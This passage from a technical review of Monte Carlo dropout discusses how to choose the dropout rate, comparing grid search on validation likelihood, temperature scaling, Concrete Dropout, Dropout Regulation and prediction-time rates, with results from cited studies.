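| Patches | 0.10: 0.136 | 0.10: 0.198 | 0.15: 1.02 |
| Channels | 0.20: 0.128 | 0.15: 0.195 | 0.15: 0.986 |
| Blocks of layers | 0.25: 0.147 | 0.10: 0.202 | 0.25: 0.975 |

Every version improved greatly on the single pass. The best rate depended on both the data and the kind of dropout. On SVHN it was 0.35 when dropping single units but 0.10 when dropping patches. Neighbouring positions in an image layer carry similar information, so removing one loses little and the network can tolerate a higher rate. Removing a whole patch loses much more. A rate reported for one kind of dropout therefore doesn't carry over to another.

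Zhang and colleagues also plotted test NLL against the rate. The curve for blocks of layers was the flattest, so a slightly wrong rate raises NLL the least there. The curve for patches rose steeply beyond its minimum on all three data sets. They suspected that a fixed 3 by 3 patch was too large for the later layers, whose outputs are only a few positions wide. A coarse grid of rates is safe when the curve is flat but can miss the minimum when it is steep.

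On the two CIFAR sets, higher dropout rates improved calibration but worsened accuracy and NLL. Selecting the rate by calibration error would therefore give a higher rate and a less accurate model than selecting it by NLL.

### Two tuning examples from 2026

Recent applications still use grid search to choose the dropout rate, but often with a criterion other than NLL. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for 4MOST, a telescope survey expected to collect up to 40 million spectra in five years. Their network has about 122,000 parameters and sorts spectra into 13 types of star, galaxy and quasar. They used 70% of 260,000 labelled spectra for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and searched a grid of dropout rates and weight decays.

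Weight decay made little difference. Accuracy was clearly highest at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and Barton and colleagues chose 12.5%, the most accurate setting. They used NLL only to decide when to stop training. On the test set, over three seeds and with 100 passes, MC dropout reached an accuracy of 92.6%, against 91.5% for the same network without dropout. Its calibration error was no better (1.80% against 1.78%). Its NLL was 0.210, but they gave no NLL for the network without dropout, although they could have computed one from its softmax outputs, so their results don't show how much dropout improved the probabilities. They used the same 12.5% for a second data set of simulated spectra. It worked well there too, with an accuracy of 93.9% against 92.8%, but the grid they show covers only the first data set.

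With this much data, accuracy and NLL might well have picked similar rates, since the accuracy curve was broad. This is a guess, but computing the NLL of the networks already in the grid would have tested it without extra training.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, used MC dropout to give a confidence score to each answer from five open language models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics word problems. The model first wrote its answer with dropout off. They then kept the text fixed, switched dropout on, and used mutual information to measure how much the predicted probabilities of the final answer's tokens (word pieces or digits) varied between passes. The score was one minus the mutual information, cut off at 0 and 1 and averaged over the tokens.

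They chose the rate separately for each combination of model and problem set by trying 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on 100 examples. They did not retrain the models at each rate, which would have taken far too much compute, so the search needed only forward passes. The selected rate had the lowest calibration error and the lowest Brier score in all 15 combinations. They did not report NLL, and their score is badly suited to it because a score cut off at exactly 0 gives an infinite NLL if the answer is right.

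The results were very sensitive to the dropout rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the calibration error was 0.159 at a rate of 0.10, 0.510 at 0.15 and 0.576 at 0.20. On GSMHard, a harder set, the same model's error fell from 0.308 at 0.10 to 0.141 at 0.20. Ma and colleagues suggest that harder problems may need stronger perturbations to produce useful variation. A simpler explanation for this model is that raising the rate lowers its confidence in every answer. That reduces calibration error on GSMHard, where it answered only 35% of the questions correctly, but increases it on GSM8K, where it answered 82% correctly.

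The lowest rate in the grid, 0.10, won in 11 of the 15 combinations, and the calibration error often rose several-fold at the next rate. The best rate for those combinations may well be below 0.10, which the search did not test. The search also used only 100 tuning examples, or about ten for each of the ten confidence bins, so the calibration error is noisy. For Qwen3-8B on GSMHard it fell from 0.067 on the tuning examples to 0.028 on the evaluation set, while for Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, the third problem set, it rose from 0.038 to 0.061. Noise of this size can't explain a jump from 0.159 to 0.510, but it could easily decide between two rates on a finer grid.

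## What a good validation score does and does not show

The grid search ends with one number per dropout rate, and several properties of the predictions go into that number. Take a regression network with mean squared error E on held-out data, and treat each prediction as a single Gaussian with total variance v, the noise variance plus the variance across masks. If v is the same for every input, the average NLL is

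½ log(2πv) + E / (2v),

which is lowest at v = E. A more accurate mean helps most. Halving the typical error, with v adjusted to match, lowers the NLL by log 2 = 0.69. Getting the overall width right matters less: a v twice as large as E costs 0.10, and one half as large costs 0.15. Putting the width in the right places also helps. Suppose the mean squared error is 1 on half of the inputs and 7 on the other half. A network with v = 4 everywhere has an NLL of 2.11, and one with v = 1 and v = 7 in the right places has 1.91.

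Because these effects add up, a model with a worse predictive mean can have a higher likelihood. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted two Gaussian processes to 100 noisy points on a sine curve. The first followed the curve closely, with a root-mean-square error of 0.355, but its noise variance was fixed at 1.6, far above the true value. The second missed the curve and returned to the prior mean, with an error of 0.737, but its noise level was fitted to the data and its test log-likelihood was much better. Retuning the noise precision τ for every dropout rate prevents this particular reversal.

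### Noise and spread in the same total

The formula contains only the total v, so the score barely depends on how the total divides into noise and spread. Here are two models with the same means and a mean squared error of 4:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 3.9 | 1 |
| Variance across masks | 0.1 | 3 |
| NLL of one new reading | 2.112 | 2.112 |
| Predicted standard deviation for the average of 100 new readings at one input | 0.37 | 1.73 |
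| NLL of two new readings at one input, if A's split is right | 4.22 | 5.05 |

With 100 passes, the estimate for B would be about 0.01 higher because of the finite-sample bias, but that difference is too small to guide the choice of model. In practice, though, more data would hardly improve the predictions under A, while it would remove most of the error under B.

Comparing the sizes of the spreads doesn't settle which split is right. The comparison may not even be meaningful across kinds of model, since *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty have different ranges in different models. The last row of the table suggests that scoring several outcomes together is a better test, because noise is independent from one reading to the next, while an error in the function shifts both readings the same way.

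Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, built a benchmark on this idea. They generated two-class problems with two input variables from random networks, so that the true probabilities were known, and measured the KL divergence of predictions from the truth for one label and for ten labels jointly. A plain network scored 0.129 for single labels and 1.367 for ten, and dropout was practically the same at 0.128 and 1.347. The best method, a form of posterior sampling, scored 0.122 and 0.947 but needed orders of magnitude more computation. They tuned the dropout rate, weight decay and network by grid search on a criterion that included the joint score, so a poor choice of tuning criterion doesn't explain dropout's poor joint result. In a task where a network had to choose actions and learn from the results, performance followed the joint score, not the single-label score.

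These problems are tiny, but *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) found the same separation on ImageNet, where adding a small extra network to an image classifier barely changed its ordinary log-loss but greatly improved its joint log-loss. Computing a joint score with MC dropout requires using the same masks for all inputs within each pass, as does predicting a total.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Validation data is usually split at random from the same dataset as the training data, so the score measures performance on familiar inputs. It doesn't test whether MC dropout warns of unfamiliar inputs, although getting that warning is one of the main reasons to use it.

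Jin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*, trained a classifier on sensor readings from a large cooling machine, covering normal operation and the most severe level of each of six faults. They wanted it to flag milder faults that it had never seen. The dropout rate therefore had to give accurate, confident predictions on familiar states and high uncertainty on mild faults. They wrote that cross-validation can check the first requirement but not the second, because the unfamiliar data are missing at training time.

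They showed the predictions at dropout rates of 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At 0 the predictions had no spread, and at 0.5 they were worse even on familiar states. They raised the rate until the predicted probabilities began to fall quickly and the variances to rise quickly, and chose 0.1. For each of twelve mild faults, they listed every class with a probability above 20% or a high variance across dropout masks. The list contained the right fault in all twelve cases, compared with two for a network without dropout.

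Part of this comes from longer lists, which averaged 2.7 of the seven classes against 1.2. But random lists of that length would contain the right class in only about five cases, so the spread was informative. The choice of 0.1 has less support, because Jin and colleagues compared the five rates only on familiar states. The study doesn't show whether 0.03 or 0.2 would have done better on the mild faults.

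One remedy is to hold out unfamiliar data on purpose, such as one intermediate severity level or a whole region of the input space. Validation NLL then tests one kind of unfamiliarity, though the next unfamiliar input may be of another kind. Valdenegro-Toro shows an example of an MC dropout network trained on handwritten digits that has low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing. A better validation set also can't fix problems that occur at every dropout rate. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance between two clusters of data never exceeds the larger of the variances at the clusters.

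### Likelihood and closeness to the posterior

A better likelihood need not mean a better approximation to the posterior, even when some test points lie in a gap in the training data. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a noisy cubic curve with no data between −1 and 1, and tested them on points spaced evenly from −4 to 4. Their reference for the exact posterior was a very long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method. Its uncertainty widened in the gap, as it should. Probabilistic backpropagation, the method that MC dropout beat on the UCI benchmark, gave the same mean but far less uncertainty there. Its NLL was still better, 0.25 against 0.42, because the curve happened to run close to the mean in the gap.

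On a second data set, where the prior suited the data, the score was a better guide. The NLL was 1.40 for the reference, 5.99 for dropout and 106.78 for probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout's 95% intervals contained 60% of the test points, compared with 86% for the reference.

Deshpande and colleagues showed how widening an approximate posterior can raise the test likelihood. They fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise grew with the input, but their model assumed a constant noise variance of 1. The exact posterior gave the slope a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.07. They then gradually widened an accurate approximation to that posterior. The test log-likelihood rose because the wider predictions covered the noise that the model had left out, and the version with the highest score gave the slope an interval of −0.29 to 1.99. That interval includes zero, so a researcher relying on it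 could not tell whether the input had any effect. Raising the dropout rate can widen predictions in much the same way.

Some stretched approximations also had a significantly higher log-likelihood than the exact posterior when the model was correct and there were ten data points. This example is atypical because the true weights were −2 and −1, while the prior centres both weights on zero and makes them strongly correlated. Only about 2.5% of draws from that prior lie as far out. Averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, no prediction has a higher expected log-likelihood than the exact posterior's. However, few people choose a prior over network weights carefully enough to rely on that average.

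Held-out likelihood estimates how far the predictions are from the process that generates the data. The exact posterior's own predictions can differ from that process when data are scarce or the model is wrong. With a correct model and enough data, predictions close to that process are also close to the exact posterior's, but then little epistemic uncertainty is left to measure.

These objections do not apply to someone who only wants good predictions. Yao and colleagues accept test log-likelihood as a criterion for choosing between models, and Deshpande and colleagues call it a compelling choice for prediction. If the masks are part of the model, there is no posterior for the rate to match. The objections matter when people read the spread as the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. To check that reading, Deshpande and colleagues suggest comparing the spread with exact answers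 in simple models, or with a long sampling run.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier's NLL also includes errors of overall confidence, which are cheap to remove. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for this purpose, replaces each class probability π_c by

π_c^(1/T) / Σ_k π_k^(1/T),

where T here is the temperature, not the number of passes. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The user picks the T with the lowest NLL on held-out data. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

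Temperature scaling can change which dropout rate has the lower validation NLL. Suppose a two-class network trained at one dropout rate is right 90% of the time and always assigns probability 0.99 to its predicted class, while a network trained at a higher rate is right 88% of the time and always assigns 0.88. Their NLLs are 0.47 and 0.37, so the higher rate scores better. A temperature of 2.1 lowers the first network's 0.99 to 0.90 and its NLL to 0.33. The second network is already calibrated, so its NLL stays at 0.37 and the lower rate now scores better.

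Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found such reversals in practice. On ImageNet, giving each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the image improved accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the crops improved the log-likelihood too. They recommend comparing methods only by the log-likelihood at each one's best temperature, which they call the calibrated log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10, comparing methods this way reduced most of the advantage that dropout and other Bayesian methods had over a single plain network. Of the two architectures on which they used dropout, it kept a lead on VGG but not on a wide residual network.

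*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to tuning. It uses a known decomposition of NLL into calibration error and refinement error, and proves that calibration error is the part of NLL that the best possible relabelling of the predicted probabilities removes, while refinement error is the part that remains. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest validation NLL was best for neither. The paper recommends choosing by validation NLL after temperature scaling. Choosing the stopping point and the other settings this way gave a lower test NLL on most tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were noisier on smaller sets. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) also recommends choosing hyperparameters by performance after such corrections.

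For MC dropout, this means fitting a temperature to the stored predictions at each rate and comparing the NLLs afterwards, which adds little compute to the grid search. In regression, tuning τ for each rate already serves the same purpose. The scaling can come before or after the averaging, as *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) describes for ensembles. If three passes give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.61 when applied to each pass and 0.69 when applied to the average. The search should use the same order as the finished system.

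*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* argues that a single temperature treats every input alike, so a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others stays miscalibrated. This is a reason to prefer the corrected score, which includes only the error that no global adjustment can remove.

### Noise in the validation score

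A validation NLL is an average over N examples, so its standard error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the per-example NLL. Deshpande and colleagues suggest an interval of two standard errors on either side of each model's average, and conclude that one model is better only if the intervals don't overlap.

The one-weight model from earlier shows how many examples this takes. With the slope estimated correctly, a dropout rate of 0.1 has an expected NLL 0.032 higher than a rate of zero. The NLL of one example has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it takes nearly 7,000 examples for the intervals to separate. But both rates are scored on the same examples, so it's better to take the difference in NLL on each example. That difference has a standard deviation of only 0.19. Its standard error is 0.019 with 100 examples, and 0.032 equals two standard errors at about 140 examples.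 Neighbouring rates are harder to separate. A rate of 0.01 is worse than zero by only 0.001, which takes about 6,000 examples to detect even with paired differences.

With a few hundred validation examples, the position of the minimum is partly due to chance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much harm this does. They reanalysed seven public collections of hyperparameter searches and checked whether each search had at some point selected a setting with a better test score than its final one. Excluding runs in which tuning brought almost no improvement, about 60% had no such loss, and about 10% ended with a setting that did worse on test data than the one they started from. The problem was worst on small data sets.

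A grid of seven dropout rates is probably safer than most of those searches because it offers fewer chances to pick a lucky setting. Schneider and colleagues also rightly point out that the winner's optimistic validation score does no harm if people use it only to rank settings. When data are scarce, ten-fold cross-validation helps. It trains ten networks, each leaving out a different tenth of the data for validation. Schneider and colleagues cite a comparison on 64 data sets in which it reduced the gap between validation and test scores relative to a single split, but required ten times as much computation.

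### Why the best rate can be close to zero

Suppose again that the mean squared error is 4, of which 3.9 is noise. The remaining 0.1 is squared error in the function, which is 0 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. A network with no spread and a noise variance of 4 has an NLL of 2.112. Adding the correct spread on every input lowers the NLL by only 0.00016. If dropout also raises the mean squared error by a tenth of a percent, the NLL rises by 0.0005, about three times the gain. A dropout rate of zero then gives the lowest NLL, and no realistic validation set could detect the benefit of the correct spread.

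Once noise dominates the error, a dropout rate above zero does little to improve validation NLL unless dropout also improves the mean prediction. Dropout often improves the mean when data are scarce, but may not when data are plentiful or the network has other regularisation. Ashukha and colleagues removed the 30% dropout from a standard wide residual network because the network underfitted, and saw no significant drop in performance.

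Zhang and colleagues selected much higher dropout rates in their search, but they did not rescale the predictions. Averaging over dropout masks corrects overconfidence much as a temperature does, so the best rates would probably have been lower if they had fitted a temperature at each rate.

A user who needs the spread of the predictions, for instance to decide which examples to label next, shouldn't choose the dropout rate by NLL alone. One sensible compromise is to keep every rate whose paired difference in NLL from the best rate is within noise, then choose among those using held-out unfamiliar inputs or a joint score.

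### Other criteria

Accuracy suits tasks where only the chosen label matters. On images, it often leads to nearly the same choice as NLL. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between accuracy and calibrated log-likelihood across many methods. On the tabular data sets, however, Berta and colleagues found that stopping by accuracy often gave a poor NLL even after temperature scaling. Accuracy also barely reflects spread, because masks can affect it only by changing which class ranks first.

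Calibration error is a useful check on a model already chosen, but a poor way to choose one, because a well-calibrated model may still not separate right answers from wrong ones. Ashukha and colleagues point out that the usual estimates of calibration error are biased by an amount that differs between models. When they changed the number of bins in a refined estimate, the ranking of the same methods changed. Calibration error also concerns total uncertainty, and *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found no earlier work that tested the calibration of the epistemic part specifically.

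If a person will review doubtful cases, the goal is to detect errors. Ranking measures such as average precision aren't comparable across dropout rates, because each model makes different errors. Suppose a reviewer checks the 20 least certain of 100 images for each of two networks. The first network makes 20 errors, and the reviewer catches 15. The second makes 5, and the reviewer catches 1. The first network's uncertainty identifies its errors much better, but five errors remain in the other 80 images, compared with four for the second. A better criterion is accuracy on the cases that aren't referred to the reviewer, computed at several referral rates.

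The medical-imaging paper on boundary calibration discusses a related score, the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The score needs a threshold for "certain", and a prediction just past the threshold counts the same as a very overconfident one. A model that is certain about everything gets a score equal to its accuracy, so this score doesn't guarantee a useful spread either.

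More generally, the choice of score should depend on how the predictions will be used. Deshpande and colleagues recommend scoring rules that target the quantity of interest, such as squared error for a mean. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends this idea to uncertainty measures, deriving them from the task's loss.

Choosing settings by the marginal likelihood P(D), also called the evidence, would remove the need for a validation set. This is practical for models where P(D) is computable, such as Gaussian processes, but it can still mislead. The Gaussian process that missed the sine curve had all its settings chosen by maximising P(D). The MC dropout training objective can't serve as a substitute because, unlike the ELBO, it doesn't bound log P(D).

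## Setting the rate by gradient descent or after training

A grid search trains a new network for every candidate rate, so it isn't feasible for choosing a separate rate for each layer of a deep network. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) mentions two remedies, better search algorithms and gradient methods. The best-known gradient method is Concrete Dropout, introduced by Gal and colleagues in 2017, which learns one rate per layer in a single training run. Other methods adjust the rate between epochs, or leave a trained network unchanged and choose a rate only for the prediction passes.

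### Why the ELBO can choose a rate

Gradient descent can set p if the objective is the ELBO. With the prior and noise level fixed, any change to q that raises the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior, including a change in p. This also works with the quasi-KL, because the constant it omits doesn't depend on p. Gradient descent on the ordinary training loss would instead drive p to zero, because masks usually make the training data harder to fit.

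The usual dropout loss lacks one term that depends on p, the entropy of the mask, and Gal and colleagues put it back. For a layer whose input has K units under dropout, the divergence from the prior is, up to a constant,

(l²(1 − p)/2) ‖M‖² − K H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The objective per training example is the average NLL plus 1/N times this divergence, summed over layers. The entropy term therefore pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, while the NLL pulls it towards zero.

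The width of the layer and the amount of data decide which pull is stronger. When the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, H(p) rises from 0.325 to 0.500, a gain of 0.175 per unit. Per training example, the entropy term then lowers the objective by:

| Units in the layer | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0088 | 0.000088 |
| 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.0018 |

If we ignore the weight penalty, the objective favors the higher rate when that rate raises the average training NLL by less than the amount in the table. With 1,000 examples, a layer of 1,024 units can move to 0.2 even if the fit gets much worse, but a layer of 50 units can't. With 100,000 examples, even the wide layer can move to 0.2 only if the extra masking barely raises the training NLL.

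### A mask with a gradient

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in p. Software can draw an ordinary mask by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 for each unit and zeroing the unit if u is above 1 − p. At p = 0.1, a unit with u = 0.85 stays on. It also stays on at p = 0.11, so for almost every u the derivative is zero. One way round this uses the probability of each mask instead of the mask itself, but Gal and colleagues found its gradient estimates too noisy. They replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve taken from the Concrete distribution, a continuous stand-in for a coin flip:

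z̃ = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t ),

where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and t is a temperature, which their code sets to 0.1. The variable z̃ is the drop indicator. It is close to 1 for a dropped unit and close to 0 for a kept one, and the layer multiplies the unit's output by (1 − z̃)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1, u = 0.5 gives a z̃ of almost 0 and u = 0.95 gives 0.999, close to the 0 and 1 of an ordinary mask. At u = 0.9, z̃ is 0.5, and it rises to 0.74 if p rises to 0.11, so the loss changes smoothly with p. Only about 5% of units get a z̃ between 0.05 and 0.95 at these settings, and most of the gradient comes through them. A lower temperature would make the masks more like ordinary ones, but the gradient would come through fewer units.

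The temperature still has to be chosen. *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (2026) counts the temperature and the prior length-scale as the two hyperparameters that Concrete Dropout introduces when it removes the rate as a hyperparameter. That paper uses p for the keep probability, so the same sigmoid gives a keep indicator. The entropy term doesn't change because H(p) = H(1 − p), but the factor 1 − p in the weight penalty becomes p.

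An older method avoids the problem by using Gaussian noise, which is easy to differentiate, so training can adjust the noise level. It multiplies each output by noise with mean 1 and variance α, which matches the mean and variance of a rescaled dropout mask when α = p/(1 − p). The method does about as well as ordinary dropout when α is tuned by hand, but Gal and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the learned version was known to underperform. Its approximation to the divergence becomes inaccurate above α = 1, so users have to cap α at 1, which corresponds to a dropout rate of 0.5. Hron and colleagues showed that the method's prior generally leaves no proper posterior to approximate.

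### What Concrete Dropout learned

On the noisy straight-line data from the thesis, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The rates fall with more data, as they should, but slowly. The entropy term may explain why. In a layer of 1,024 units with 10,000 examples, the entropy term balances the training NLL at a rate of 0.3 when raising the rate by another 0.1 would increase the NLL by only about 0.009 per example.

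On MNIST, networks with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. As the training set grew, the learned dropout rates in the first two layers went to zero, while those in the last two changed little. Wider networks learned higher rates in every layer except the first. The first-layer rate reached zero only when there were many examples relative to the size of the network, so Gal and colleagues advise against removing input dropout in advance. The input rates always went to zero in the UCI networks, but those had only 50 units per layer.

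The UCI experiments also allow a comparison with hand-tuned rates. Gal and colleagues learned the noise precision τ along with the rates, but the optimisation was slow and they stopped it before it converged. They report scores both from that point and after a final step that refitted τ alone. The hand-tuned scores are the two-layer results from the 2016 update. All values are average test NLLs:

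| Data set | Hand-tuned rate | Learned rates | Learned rates, τ refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 2.34 | 2.72 | 2.35 |
| Concrete Strength | 2.82 | 3.51 | 3.12 |
| Energy Efficiency | 1.48 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Kin8nm | −1.10 | −0.65 | −1.24 |
| Naval Propulsion | −4.32 | −5.87 | −5.89 |
| Power Plant | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Protein Structure | 2.70 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Wine Quality Red | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.94 |
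| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 1.37 | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| Average rank of four | 2.56 | 3.56 | 2.44 |

A deep Gaussian process, the fourth method compared, came first with 1.44. Refitting τ moved Concrete Dropout from last place to level with hand tuning, with the weights and rates unchanged. The difference between 2.44 and 2.56 is well within the standard errors of 0.39 and 0.23. On Energy Efficiency, the typical error was almost the same for both methods (0.46 and 0.47), so nearly all of the improvement from 1.48 to 0.84 comes from better predictive widths. This fits the suspicion that the noise level in the 2016 results was out of date.

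Optimizing the ELBO therefore gave rates that did about as well on held-out likelihood as those found by searching on held-out likelihood, and it took only one run. But the comparison is weak evidence about the rates themselves, because the noise level mattered so much more. Gal and colleagues also still needed validation data to set the prior length-scale by hand for each UCI data set. On MNIST they tried six length-scales and found that the ELBO was highest near the one with the best test likelihood, but they saw no such agreement for other hyperparameters. For someone who cares mainly about predictions, the ELBO is therefore useful for setting many rates at once with little compute, and validation NLL is the better choice for everything else. A validation search over six length-scales takes six training runs, however many layers the network has.

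The saving matters most for large networks. Gal and colleagues tested Concrete Dropout on a network of about a hundred layers that labels every pixel in street scenes from the CamVid benchmark. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. The network scored 65.8 without dropout, 67.2 with MC dropout at a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, and 67.4 with Concrete Dropout. They call the 0.2-point gain over hand-tuning marginal, but calibration also improved, and the network did not have to be trained several times. The learned rates converged to nearly the same values from any starting value between 0.05 and 0.5. They were high in the second and last layers and close to zero in the first and middle ones, whereas an earlier grid search on a similar kind of network had favoured dropout in the middle.

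### Learned rates in recent engineering models

In the ELBO, N, K and τ fix the strength of the entropy term, but recent users often set it by hand. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) puts 25 Concrete Dropout layers into a network that imitates crash simulations, starts every rate at 0.10 and weights the regulariser by 0.001. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) use a weight of 0.0001 for large transformer networks that predict air flow and crash deformation, and do not scale it by layer width or the amount of data. Once the weight is arbitrary, the argument that the learned rate brings q closer to the posterior no longer applies, and the method is a way of training with adjustable noise.

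The rates can still change a lot. In Tangsali and colleagues' crash model, 18 rates started at 0.05, and those in the part that encodes the car's geometry soon approached 0.5. With a weight of 0.0001, this change lowers the entropy penalty by only 0.00005 per layer. Masking nearly half of those features must therefore have barely raised the training error, or even reduced it.

Training ran for 200 epochs, but the final model is the network from epoch 30, which had the lowest validation error. The dropout rates were still changing at that point, so their values in the final model depend partly on when validation error was lowest. Anyone who stops training early with Concrete Dropout should monitor the rates as well as the loss.

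Learned rates also did not give intervals the right overall width. On car aerodynamics, with 3,252 training shapes, the typical error was 4.3 times the standard deviation across 20 passes, and the nominal 95% intervals contained 51% of the true values. This was partly expected, because the intervals used only the spread across passes, with no noise term. The simulations have no random noise, but the network still makes errors that every mask shares, and the spread does not include them. On a data set of airfoils, the same method was off by a factor of only 1.2. Multiplying the standard deviations by constants fitted on 100 held-out car shapes, between 3.6 and 5.0 depending on the output, raised coverage on new shapes of the same kind to 94.8% and lowered the NLL from 8.5 to 1.2.

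### Steering the rate by the validation gap

Dropout Regulation, which Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation*, needs neither a divergence nor a gradient for p. It works like a thermostat. After each epoch it measures the gap ε between the validation loss and the training loss, and raises the rate for the next epoch if the gap is large. With one rate for all layers, the rule is

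u = K_p (ε + (1/T_i) Σ ε), and p = 1 − e⁻ᵘ, or 0 if u is negative,

where the sum runs over all epochs so far and K_p and T_i are constants that the user chooses. In the main experiment K_p was 10 and T_i was 10,000, so the sum hardly counted. A gap of 0.02 then gives a rate of 0.18, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.63.

Theobald and colleagues tested Dropout Regulation on photographs of cats and dogs, using 8,000 training images and a pretrained network of which they retrained only the last layers. Its accuracy was 93.4%, against 92.8% for fixed-rate MC dropout and 93.2% for a network without dropout. They scored uncertainty by the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, counting a prediction as uncertain if its uncertainty was above average. Dropout Regulation and Concrete Dropout both scored 0.758, the network without dropout 0.716 and fixed-rate MC dropout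 0.707. The network without dropout beat fixed-rate MC dropout because, with so few errors to flag, any extra uncertainty on correct answers lowers the score.

The rule can also become unstable. With 200 training images and K_p = 0.5, the rate climbed past 0.5, the network could no longer learn, and both losses got worse together. This closed the gap, so the rule cut the rate steeply, the network recovered and overfitted, and the rate rose sharply again. Setting K_p to 0.15 avoided this. Theobald and colleagues limit the effect of these swings by keeping the network from the epoch with the best validation loss, so the final choice here also depends on validation data. A more basic weakness is that the gap measures overfitting, so a network with no gap gets a rate of zero and its predictions have no spread, even if the data leave much uncertain.

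### Choosing the rate after training

Some networks already in use were trained without dropout. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2020), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, keep the weights fixed, apply dropout only at prediction time, and try 20 log-spaced rates between 0 and 1. They choose the rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL). The search needs only forward passes.

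Using a separate rate at prediction time also removes a conflict in the one-weight model, where a single rate had to set both the shrinkage and the spread. With a true slope of 2 and 1,000 training points, training at p = 0.1 gives an average slope of 1.8. If the software rescales the surviving outputs, the average stays at 1.8 whatever the prediction-time rate, and a rate of 0.0003 gives a spread of 0.03, which matches the posterior. Melis and colleagues' language models also did best when the rate was lower at prediction time than in training. However, choosing the prediction-time rate by NLL does not necessarily give the posterior spread.

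Loquercio and colleagues justify the search with a lemma. It states that the rates minimising KL(posterior ‖ q) are those that minimise

Σ_d [ ½ log v_d + (y_d − ŷ_d)² / (2 v_d) ],

where ŷ_d is the mean prediction for example d and v_d its total variance. This is the Gaussian NLL without its constant. The proof assumes that the outputs are normally distributed, that the labels contain almost no noise and that the trained network predicts them very well.

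Even with these assumptions, the lemma looks doubtful. It uses the divergence from the posterior to q, the reverse of the one in the ELBO, and Le Folgoc and colleagues' example shows that this divergence is infinite for dropout. It is infinite at every rate, so minimising it cannot identify a best one. The proof also assumes that distributions over weights match whenever the distributions over predictions do, although very different weights can give the same predictions. Finally, the lemma's sum is over the training set, where errors are smaller than on new inputs, so using it would tend to give too low a rate. The recipe makes sense without the lemma, as a way to get good predictive widths from held-out data.

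The method also passes the known noise of the camera through the network and adds the resulting variance to the spread across 20 passes. These are the NLLs on three tasks:

| Task | Dropout in training and prediction | Sensor noise only | Trained variance output plus dropout | Prediction-time rate plus sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle from road images | −0.72 | −0.89 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
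| Future motion of an object | 6.96 | 5.74 | 5.28 | 4.07 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 4.79 | 15.2 | – | 2.65 |

On steering, the network with a trained variance output had a slightly better NLL but a larger error (0.11 against 0.09), because it had to learn the variance as well as the angle. On the other two tasks, Loquercio and colleagues' method had the best accuracy and NLL. They did not test the prediction-time rate without the sensor noise, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the rate.

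Adding dropout to a network that was trained without it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Rate-In*, Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) added dropout to image classifiers after training. On slides of colon tissue, accuracy fell from 90% without dropout to 87% at a rate of 0.05, 75% at 0.10 and 41% at 0.20. On kidney cells, it fell from 68% to 53% at a rate of 0.05. A log-spaced grid of rates that extends well below 0.05 is therefore sensible.

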